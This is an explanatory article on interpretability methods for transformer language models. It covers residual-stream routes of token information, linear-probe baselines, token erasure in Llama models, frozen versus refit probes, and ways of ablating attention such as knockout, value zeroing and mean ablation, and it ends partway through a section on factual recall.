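# Using attention ablation to test how transformer components carry token information across layers

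## The routes by which token information reaches a later layer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that represent a sequence as vectors, one for each token (piece of text), and revise every vector at each layer. A simple classifier trained on one of these vectors can often identify the token at that position, or just before it, several layers into the model. Researchers use attention ablation to find out how that information got there. They switch off some or all of the model's attention, the operation that moves information between positions, and check whether the classifier still works.

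A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary has about 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2 7B and 128,000 in Llama 3 8B. Common words usually get one token. Rarer words get several, and the cuts often ignore meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". To treat "northeastern" as one word, a model has to combine information that starts out at four positions, or places in the token sequence, which makes split words a convenient test case.

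### The layer update

The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. In Llama 2 7B an embedding has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers follow. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. The first addition comes from the layer's attention module, the second from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state, meaning the value of the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_t^{(0)}$ for the embedding. Then

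$$u_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(u_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $u_t^{(\ell)}$ is the halfway state that the MLP receives. Like Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, these equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales each module's input.

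An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel and whose outputs add up. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, one head at position $t$ computes

$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\; h_j^{(\ell-1)}\, W_{OV}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are positive numbers that sum to one. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position $t$ with a key vector from each position $j$ and passing the scores through a softmax. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head reads from position $j$ and in which directions it writes the result. The sum stops at $t$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The sum includes $j = t$, so a position can attend to itself.

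The MLP computes $g(u_t W_{in})\,W_{out}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. No position other than $t$ appears in that formula, and none appears in the residual connection, which is just the first term of each addition. Suppose, then, that every head attended only to its own position. The hidden state at $t$ would depend on token $t$ and its place in the text, however many layers followed. Anything that a hidden state has received from an earlier token came in through an attention module. (A classifier can still guess an earlier token that never arrived. "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard", as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, note, and anyone who sees "vard" can guess the rest. Probe scores need a baseline for this reason.)

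Some models depart from these equations. In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, a layer's attention module and MLP both start from $h_t^{(\ell-1)}$, so the first MLP receives only its own token. Several large models of 2026 change the residual connection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream of several parallel vectors, $X_\ell$, with the update $X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$. The matrix $B_\ell$ has non-negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one, so it can mix the vectors between layers. According to Kimi, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes this scheme, in which the input to a layer is a softmax-weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, or of blocks of them. The weights differ from layer to layer, so an early layer's output can contribute little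 to one layer's input and more to the next layer's. Much of the evidence on split words comes from Llama models, which keep the plain sum.

### Four routes

With the plain sum, the hidden state after layer $m$ is the embedding plus everything that the modules have added since:

$$h_t^{(m)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Big( a_t^{(\ell)} + f_t^{(\ell)} \Big),$$

where $a$ stands for attention outputs and $f$ for MLP outputs. Information about the token at position $j$ can be present in this sum for four reasons.

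The residual connection may have carried the token information unchanged. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added by one layer stays by default until another layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some components do delete information. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mostly to the present token and tend to write back the negative of what they read. Feucht and colleagues later found that, in the early layers of both Llama models, the last token of a split word rapidly loses linearly readable information about itself and the tokens before it.

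Attention may have copied the information from another position. The simplest case is a head that attends to the previous token, and Elhage and colleagues found one in the first layer of a two-layer model. Information can also travel indirectly, from $j$ to an intermediate position and from there to $t$. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tests such indirect routes on a task in which the model must repeat an entity's name. The experimenters removed the intermediate context tokens' attention to the entity and left every other attention pathway in place. In two of five sentence templates, late layers at the end of the text then attended far less to the entity, and the copying failed even though the direct path was still open. In the other three templates, this attention fell little or not at all. A researcher who cuts only the direct link between two positions may therefore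 block little of the information flow, or may be cutting the wrong link.

A head may also rewrite the information when a position attends to itself. This adds nothing from other positions, but $W_{OV}$ maps the information already there into new directions. That may make it easier for a classifier to decode, or harder if the new term cancels the old one. Blocking attention between positions leaves this route open, whereas zeroing the output of the whole attention module closes it.

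Lastly, an MLP may have made the information readable. The MLP's output is a function of $u_t$ alone, so it cannot add anything about token $j$ that $u_t$ lacked, but it can change the form of what is there. A linear probe, the classifier that most of these experiments use, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so it misses patterns that lie only in combinations of those numbers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) measured this in networks whose further training had suppressed one feature. Linear probes for that feature scored near chance, but a nonlinear classifier made of decision trees still reached about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. The remaining information was fragile, since noise at a tenth of the hidden state's original typical size brought the trees down to chance as well. A hidden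 state can thus hold information that no linear probe finds, and a later MLP could in principle make that information linearly readable.

### One word through two layers

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) study words that are normally one token but that they artificially split into two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". In a hypothetical model with one head per layer, "po" is at position 1 and "or" is at position 2. The question is how a probe at position 2, after the second layer, can detect that the previous token was "po".

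Write $e$ for the embeddings. After the attention step of the first layer, position 2 holds

$$u_2^{(1)} = e_{or} + \alpha_{21}\, e_{po} W + \alpha_{22}\, e_{or} W.$$

The first term, $e_{or}$, comes from the residual connection. The middle term is "po" transformed by the matrix $W$, and it is the first information about "po" to reach this position. The last term is "or" transformed by $W$, which appears because position 2 also attended to itself. If $W$ maps $e_{or}$ to something close to $-e_{or}$, this term cancels part of the original. The MLP then adds some function of the whole sum.

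In the second layer, "po" can reach the probe in several ways at once. The residual connection carries forward the old copy, $\alpha_{21} e_{po} W$. The second head, with weights $\beta$ and matrix $W'$, can also read $e_{po}$ from position 1, where the residual connection has preserved it, which adds $\beta_{21} e_{po} W'$. The same head also attends to position 2, which adds $\beta_{22}\alpha_{21}\, e_{po} W W'$. With this last term, attention in this layer writes information about "po" without reading it from position 1.

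For the MLP, suppose that one coordinate of the halfway state, $x$, is $0$ when the previous token was "err" and either $+1$ or $-1$ when it was "po", with the sign depending on the rest of the sentence. Suppose also that no other coordinate helps distinguish the two tokens. No single threshold on $x$ separates "po" from "err", but two MLP neurons can compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ and write their sum to an unused coordinate. That coordinate is then $1$ for "po" and $0$ for "err", so a linear probe can read it. Linear probes would therefore separate the two tokens only after the MLP, even though $x$ already distinguished them.

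Real models show a similar division of labour. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B joins split words mainly in the second of its 32 layers. A few attention heads in that layer bring a weak signal about the first token to the last token's position, where the MLP combines it with the last token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia's early MLP layers that respond much more to "social security" than to either word paired with a different word. Each of these neurons also fires for many unrelated phrases, but the summed activity of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed.

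### From presence to route

A probe for "po" at position 2 returns one score, which is the same whichever route carried the information. A linear score of a sum is the sum of the scores, so one can also compute how much each module's output contributed to the probe's score. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same decomposition for a model's final predictions. It requires no intervention, but it attributes the score to the module that wrote the readable vector and leaves out what that module depended on. In the example, the last MLP would get a large share of the score, even though it would have had nothing about "po" to convert without the earlier attention step.

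In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of a model that handles images and text, to identify the kind of object each image patch belongs to. Performance improved over the early layers of the language model. To test whether this came from attention between patches or was a by-product of residual connections and normalisation, they stopped all image patches from attending to the patches that the model had assigned to a chosen class, and applied the same probes again. On images where the model had mistaken part of a ceiling for sky, hiding the "sky" patches sped up the correction, and hiding the correctly labelled "ceiling" patches made the result worse. This is good evidence that patches influence each other's labels through attention. However, the test used images with known confusions, and it does not measure how much the MLPs contribute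 to the general improvement.

What Wu and colleagues did is a form of ablation. In general, the researcher picks a component $c$, replaces its output with a fixed value $\tilde{c}$, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and compares. If $D$ is the accuracy of a probe at position $t$ and layer $m$, the effect of the component is

$$\Delta_c = D\big(h_t^{(m)}\big) - D\big(h_t^{(m)} \,\big|\, c \leftarrow \tilde{c}\big).$$

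The simple decomposition lacks this recomputation. If attention in layer 1 delivered "po" and an MLP in layer 2 converted it, removing the attention output also removes the MLP's contribution, so $\Delta$ includes both. The replacement $\tilde{c}$ can be zero or the component's average output over many inputs. Zero is simplest, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that it can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, in which case a drop in accuracy may reflect general damage.

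An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that causes a drop in performance. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French-specific neuron at zero in the smallest Pythia model, its loss on French text rose by 8 percent. Doing the same to a French neuron in a model about a hundred times larger raised the loss by only 0.2 percent, so the larger model evidently had other ways to process French. Likewise, if a probe can still recover "po" after a component is ablated, the component was not needed in that run, but it may well have carried the information alongside another route that was sufficient by itself.

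The residual connection is hard to ablate because it has no output of its own to replace, and cutting it would remove everything the position holds. Researchers instead delete only the information about the token from the hidden state, an operation called imposed erasure. Models with several parallel streams allow another test. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) sets two of the streams to zero at a given layer, then restores one of them and measures how much of the model's original prediction returns.

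Activation patching works in the opposite direction from ablation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the source run into the target run, and lets the target run finish. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with causal tracing, a 2022 method by Meng and colleagues. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" stops a model from answering "Seattle". The researcher then restores individual hidden states from the run without noise to find which are enough to recover the answer.

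Busigin and Pinter used patching on "poor" and "error", which are split into "po", "or" and "err", "or", so both end in the same token. They ran the model on "error" but replaced only the attention output vector at the second position in the second layer with the one from "poor". Near the end of the network, the hidden state at that position resembled "poor" more than "error". The embedding of "or" was the same in both runs, so the patched vector must have carried the difference.

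## Measuring what a linear probe can recover about a token

Each linear probe that Feucht and colleagues trained belongs to one layer $\ell$ and one offset $i$. It takes the hidden state at position $t$ after that layer and predicts the token at position $t+i$. Offset 0 means the token at the position itself, $-1$ the token before it, and $+1$ the token after it, which the model has not yet seen. The probe computes a score for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

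$$P(v) = \frac{\exp\big(w_v \cdot h_t^{(\ell)}\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big(w_u \cdot h_t^{(\ell)}\big)}$$

Every vocabulary item has its own weight vector $w_v$, so a probe for Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights (32,000 times 4,096). Training adjusts these weights and keeps the language model's own weights fixed. A probe of this size can memorise its training examples, so researchers score it on held-out text. They report either the accuracy of its top guess or its loss, which is the average of $-\ln P$ for the correct token, measured in nats. A loss of 2.16 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 12 percent for the correct token.

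### What the current token gives away

Random guessing among 32,000 possible tokens is too low a baseline for a probe, because a probe that reads only "vard" can guess that the previous token was "Har", even if attention has carried no information from that token.

The baseline for the previous token should therefore be the best guess from the current token alone. One can compute it by counting bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. The baseline should not use any earlier tokens, because the hidden state can only have learned about those through attention, and that is what the probe is supposed to detect. (For offset 0 this baseline would contain the answer, so overall token frequencies take its place.)

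*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) reports such a baseline for a 12-layer transformer. Guessing the previous token from bigram counts gave a loss of 5.24 nats. A linear probe reached 2.16 nats after layer 10 and 3.98 after layer 12, so even the final hidden state held information about the previous token beyond what the current token provides. Kim also probed an untrained network of the same design, where the loss after the last layer was 7.11 nats. Because this is worse than the bigram baseline, a probe on the trained network could have a much lower loss than one on the untrained network without detecting any information carried by attention.

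Probe scores can also be too low. At the last layer, Kim's next-token probes did worse than the model's own output layer. An output layer is normally a linear map too, apart from a normalisation step, so there was a better linear readout that the probes' training had not found. A probe's held-out accuracy is best read as a lower bound on what a linear classifier could achieve.

Another kind of control replaces the labels. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human ratings of word properties from BERT's embeddings with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was still 0.30 with shuffled ratings but only 0.01 with pure noise, so some of the apparent success came from the structure of the dataset.

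Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied a control of this kind to 25 models. Their probes predicted either a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") or a grammatical feature such as tense. They then gave every word form a random label, trained identical probes on those labels, and subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 0.4 to 0.6 for grammatical features but close to zero for dictionary forms. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations mostly explain the high accuracy for dictionary forms. This control is of little use for token identity, because a probe can only learn a random label for each word form if it can tell the word forms apart, which is nearly the same as identifying the token.

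### Token identifiability in BERT

Before the work on Llama, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a hidden state still identifies its own token. *On Identifiability in Transformers* studied BERT, a 12-layer model in which each position can attend to both earlier and later ones. The researchers trained a linear map from a layer's hidden states back to the input embeddings, then picked the nearest embedding among the tokens of the same input. At the last layer, this method found the right token 93 percent of the time.

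The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so the task was much easier than picking from a whole vocabulary. The result is still informative because it indicates that a hidden state can mix in a lot of context and still identify its token. By a gradient-based estimate, a token's own embedding accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the influence on its hidden state after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last. Neighbouring tokens were far harder to recover, especially those further away and in deeper layers.

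### Token erasure in Llama

Feucht and colleagues wondered whether the last token of a name keeps a record of the earlier ones, so that "Wars" in "Star Wars" would encode "Star". They write on their project page that they found the opposite of what they expected.

They trained probes for offsets $-3$ to $1$ on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, covering the embeddings, all 32 layers and the final output. The training text was 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. On unseen Pile text, as depth increased, the Llama 2 probes became gradually worse at predicting the current and previous tokens and better at predicting the next token.

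The main test used CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3. At the last token of the subject's name, probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers, and much of it was gone by around layer 10. Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens in the same prompts. Feucht and colleagues call the effect token erasure. Unlike imposed erasure, it occurs in the model without intervention. They also found it in 500 Wikipedia articles, at the last tokens of multi-token words and of names identified by a software tagger.

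The effect appeared for names of two or three tokens, but when a name was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it at rates near 100 percent. This suggests that the effect comes from joining several tokens, not from something about names in general.

Feucht and colleagues compared groups of tokens with each other, not with a bigram baseline. Bigram statistics are the same at every layer, so they cannot cause a drop in probe accuracy by themselves, but they complicate the result for previous tokens. A probe can use "vard" to predict "Har" only while "vard" is still decodable, so some of the drop for previous tokens may be a side effect of the drop for the current one.

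Another possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the probes saw too few examples of names in training. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for Llama 2. First, too few examples should also have lowered accuracy on the first and middle tokens of names, where the fall was much weaker or absent. Second, they counted how often the tested token sequences occurred in the probes' training text, and the median was zero both for sequences from names and for other sequences. A few of the other sequences occurred often, but the effect remained after these were removed.

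### The erasure score

If token erasure marks the places where a model joins tokens into a word, it can be used to look for such words. Feucht and colleagues define a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the fall in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at $t+i$, measured from the second layer to the tenth (layers 1 and 9 in the paper, which counts from zero). The score is

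$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\,s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{2n+1}$$

where $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if the predicted token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies before it. Losing information about tokens inside the sequence raises the score, and losing information about tokens before it lowers the score.

Take an invented word, "flumbex", split into "flum" and "bex", in the phrase "the old flumbex". With made-up probabilities, the five terms are:

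| Hidden state at | Predicted token | After layer 2 | After layer 10 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bex | bex | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| bex | flum | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.70 |
| bex | old | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| flum | old | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| flum | the | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |

The contributions add up to 1.23. Here $n = 2$, so the divisor is 5 and the score is about 0.25.

The negative terms keep the score from rewarding fragments. "Calgary" consists of "Cal", "g" and "ary". If "g" loses its information about "Cal", the fragment "g", "ary" loses points, because "Cal" lies outside it. With these terms, a two-token word can score at most 0.4 if the tokens before it stay equally readable. Feucht and colleagues report an average of 0.716 for "storm", which Llama 2 splits in two. The formula allows such a score only if the preceding tokens became easier to read, so a high score does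 not measure erasure alone.

To extract a vocabulary, they cut each document into the highest-scoring non-overlapping sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia, this gave 1,808 sequences, of which 44.9 percent were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2 percent of all multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3, whose larger vocabulary already contains more whole words, only 5 percent of the sequences were multi-token words or names, and many of the rest were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". The score picks out some plausible words, but it misses too many to serve as a test of whether a model treats a sequence as a unit.

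### What the loss does and does not establish

Feucht and colleagues did not disable any part of the model, so their study does not show which component causes the loss. The probe reads the residual stream, which sums the components' outputs, so an MLP that cancels the token's direction would produce the same curve as an attention head that does so. A component could also leave the original vector intact but add something that makes it hard for the probe to read.

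A hidden state can still carry information about a token when a linear probe fails to recover it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. The proof uses the squared distance between the two hidden states, which is a function of the model's parameters. If the activation functions are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one parameter setting gives the two prompts different hidden states. Randomly initialised parameters therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

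The proof also gives a way to recover the tokens. Someone who knows all the preceding tokens can run the model with each candidate for the next one and see which reproduces the observed hidden state. In principle, this would identify "bex" even where a linear probe fails. But the method requires access to the model and very precise hidden states, and the proof does not show that later layers can use such small differences. Token erasure is therefore a loss of linear decodability, and it may greatly affect the model's computation even though the information is still mathematically present.

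### Frozen and refit probes

In an ablation experiment, the researcher can probe the hidden states altered by the ablation with either a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned on normal runs, or a refit probe, which learns new weights from the altered states.

Suppose a number $x$ is $+1$ after "po" and $-1$ after "err", and the hidden state is normally $(x, 0)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ reads $x$ perfectly. If an intervention changes the hidden state to $(0, x)$, the frozen probe returns zero for both tokens, although the information is intact. A probe refit on the altered states learns the weights $(0, 1)$ and recovers $x$. But this does not mean that later layers can use the information in its new place, since they learned to read it from the old one. A refit probe can also learn new ways to guess the token from text statistics, so its baseline has to come from the same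 altered runs.

Brunner and colleagues found that a token's encoding can change considerably between layers. Their linear map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens when applied unchanged to layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified more than 90 percent at that layer, so a mismatch between the layers' encodings caused more than 20 points of the first map's error. The layer-12 map transferred well to earlier layers, and did even better on most of them than on layer 12. One explanation is that the directions that survive to layer 12 are present from the start, while a map trained on layer 1 also relies on directions that later layers overwrite.

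Encodings also change when a model's weights change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. The score of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refit at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting prevented about half of the drop. The other half could have occurred because information was lost or because its form changed in a way that a linear probe handles badly, and the two scores are not enough to determine which.

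*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) contains clearer examples of both outcomes. In one experiment, the old probes failed after continued training, but their performance was restored in all nine cases by a linear map with a constant shift, fitted to pairs of old and new activations. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. In another experiment, freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, which suggests that the activations had lost information, at least of the kind such probes can recover.

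A frozen probe's failure does not establish that information is absent. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this point about probes applied to new text and formatting. The study also includes a check that needs no probe. It perturbed a span of text, blocked attention from that span to the rest of the text after layer 6, and subtracted the hidden states of a clean run. The difference was exactly zero at the later readout points, so no probe could have found the perturbation there.

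Feucht and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer, so token erasure cannot be just a change in encoding between layers. But they trained each probe on all kinds of tokens together. If Llama stores token identity in different directions at the ends of words, a shared probe could miss it. Training probes only on word endings would show whether this happens.

### Later measurements

Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have directly replicated the result in another model family. Several later studies are relevant to parts of it.

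In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how the two Llama models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B copy text. They found some heads that attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word, and others that copy one token at a time. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. This fits the idea that a word's last token holds a representation of the whole word, but they did not measure whether the individual tokens had become unreadable.

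The hidden state at a word's last token does keep some information about the word's spelling, and a linear method can bring it out. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took last-token hidden states from Llama 2 7B and multiplied them by the summed weight matrices of 80 token-copying heads. In the resulting space, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" came out close to "dancing", and such spelling-related arithmetic worked better than it did on the raw hidden states. This test is easier than identifying the exact token, though, because the result only had to be closer to the correct word than to the other words in the task.

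Other studies confirm that token identity becomes harder to read with depth, but they do not separate word endings from other tokens. Li and Subramani found that the accuracy of linear probes for dictionary forms starts at 0.8 to 1.0 in English and then declines. Among their six languages, accuracy fell most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Kim's transformer lost most of its previous-token information in the last two layers, much later than token erasure occurs. Kim also built models with separate streams for storing context and for predicting the next token. The previous token stayed readable to the end in the storage stream but was gradually lost in the prediction stream. The late loss therefore seems to be tied to prediction, so it is unlikely to be the same process that Feucht and colleagues saw at word endings.

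Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained probes for the current token on models that include Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to a low point around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. They probed only the outputs of whole layers, so their results don't show whether attention or the MLPs caused these changes.

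The rise in probe accuracy after the midpoint is evidence against a permanent loss of token information. In a model with a causal mask, the identity of token $t$ enters the network only at position $t$, and position $t$ cannot read from later positions. Earlier positions provide only context from which the token might be guessed. If a probe at $t$ recovers the token better in a late layer than in a middle one, and such guesses don't explain the improvement, the information must have stayed at that position in a form that the middle-layer probe missed.

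## Ways of blocking attention and what each removes

Researchers can block attention in several ways, which differ in what they remove and in their side effects.

Write $s_{t,j}$ for the score that a head at position $t$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax. The head's output is then

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

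The value vector $v_j$, written earlier as $h_j^{(\ell-1)} W_{OV}$, is what the head reads from position $j$. Suppose a researcher wants to stop position $t$ from reading an earlier position $b$.

### Masking a score or zeroing a value

The usual method is attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced. It sets $s_{t,b}$ to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions, so position $b$ gets a weight of zero. The weights must still sum to one, so the others grow. *WISH* (2026) derives the exact change, which multiplies every remaining weight by the same factor:

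$$\alpha'_{t,j} = \frac{\alpha_{t,j}}{1 - \alpha_{t,b}}$$

Knockout leaves all other attention connections open but increases their weights. *Back to the Question* (2026), which uses knockout to study how irrelevant images mislead a model, nevertheless describes these connections as unchanged.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed value zeroing instead. It replaces $v_b$ with zero and keeps the weights:

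$$o''_t = \sum_{j \le t,\; j \ne b} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads of a BERT layer and measures how far the layer's output moves at another position. It leaves the attention pattern unchanged, whereas deleting the token's vector from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys that determine that pattern. One test sentence was "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" hidden. The word that decides between "do" and "does" is "pictures", and value zeroing identified such words better than the other layer-by-layer scores, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

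Geva and colleagues describe value zeroing as having effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. The outputs differ, though, as a small example shows. Let a head at the third position read the tokens "the", "po" and "or". The exponentials of its scores are 2, 5 and 3, so the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The value vectors are $(2,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(4,2)$. Normally the head outputs

$$0.2\,(2,0) + 0.5\,(0,4) + 0.3\,(4,2) = (1.6,\; 2.6).$$

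Zeroing the value of "po" gives $(1.6, 0.6)$, which is the normal output minus the contribution of "po". Masking "po" doubles the other two attention weights to 0.4 and 0.6 and gives $(3.2, 1.2)$. The first number doubles from its normal value of 1.6, even though "po" contributed nothing to it. A frozen probe that relies on this number could fail because of the doubling rather than the missing information.

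Value zeroing has a different weakness. The score of position $b$ still enters the softmax, so the other weights depend on which token is there. If "err" replaces "po", with an exponentiated score of 15 and a value of $(0,-4)$, the weights become 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15.

| Operation | Output with "po" | Output with "err" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 2.6) | (0.8, −2.7) |
| Mask the second position | (3.2, 1.2) | (3.2, 1.2) |
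| Zero the second position's value | (1.6, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| Mask both earlier positions | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Zero the head's output | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Replace the output with the mean of the two normal outputs | (1.2, −0.05) | (1.2, −0.05) |

With value zeroing, the output for "po" is twice the output for "err", so a refit probe could still tell the tokens apart, whereas masking makes the outputs identical. Masking is therefore safer for testing whether any information about a token gets through, while value zeroing is better for keeping the other positions' contributions unchanged.

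Whether masking or value zeroing changes the head's output more depends on the blocked value $v_b$. Let $\mu$ be the average of the remaining values, weighted by their attention. Masking changes the output by $\alpha_{t,b}(\mu - v_b)$, and value zeroing changes it by $-\alpha_{t,b}v_b$. Masking therefore has the smaller effect if $v_b$ resembles the other values, and the larger effect if $v_b$ is close to zero. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) makes the same comparison for whole sets of tokens. There, renormalising the weights could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model had to keep for a given loss, but the size of the reduction varied between models.

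A larger local change does not always have a larger final effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking the marker that opens a robot-control model's input with zeroing that marker's value. On average, masking changed the attention module's output more than zeroing did, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting states. The comparison leaves out cases where some head gave the marker almost all of its weight, because dividing by $1-\alpha_{t,b}$ is then numerically unstable. This excluded 2.8 percent of all cases, but about half of the cases in layer 1.

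### Ablating heads and whole attention modules

A researcher can cut off all other positions by masking every score except $s_{t,t}$. The position then attends only to itself with a weight of 1, and the head outputs $v_t$. The position's own information therefore contributes more than usual. In the example, the contribution of "or" grows from $(1.2, 0.6)$ to $(4, 2)$.

Setting the attention module's whole output to zero also removes the update a position gets from attending to itself. The MLP then receives $h_t^{(\ell-1)}$ unchanged. Suppose a probe for the current token works with self-only attention but fails when the module outputs zero. Attention to the same position may have kept the token readable, or the missing output may have damaged the later layers in general. In either case, the failure is not evidence that the probe depended on information from other positions.

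Researchers can also zero one head at a time. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little to performance.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes. A head's output can be split into a constant part, its mean over some set of inputs, and a part that varies with the input:

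$$o_t(x) = \mu_t + \delta_t(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare two kinds of ablation. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_t(x)$. Later layers were trained with $\mu_t$ present, which is one reason zero ablation can cause the general damage mentioned earlier. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which aimed to reduce a model to the components a task needs, zero ablation required keeping more of them.

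Zero and mean ablation can also have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 percent with zero ablation and 36.3 percent with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. Zeroing five random heads reduced performance by about 6 percent.

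Mean ablation requires a choice of inputs to average over. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples and a separate mean for each position in the text. It does not ablate the first position, since the output there is the same for every input and later heads may attend to it when no other token stands out. Some researchers also let the mean depend on the context. If the mean covers many different current tokens, ablation also removes whatever the head wrote about the position's own token, which matters for experiments on token identity.

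All of these operations change the inputs to later layers, and therefore where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to keep later heads' attention fixed. The researchers first ran the model normally and recorded all attention weights. They then ablated the heads in a second run while forcing every head to use the recorded weights, so the ablation could affect later heads only through their values. The results were similar to those of ordinary ablation.

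### Attention knockout on factual prompts

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to study how models recall facts. They tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music" and the model must produce "Apple" at the last position. They blocked attention from this position to chosen tokens and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They did this in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network.

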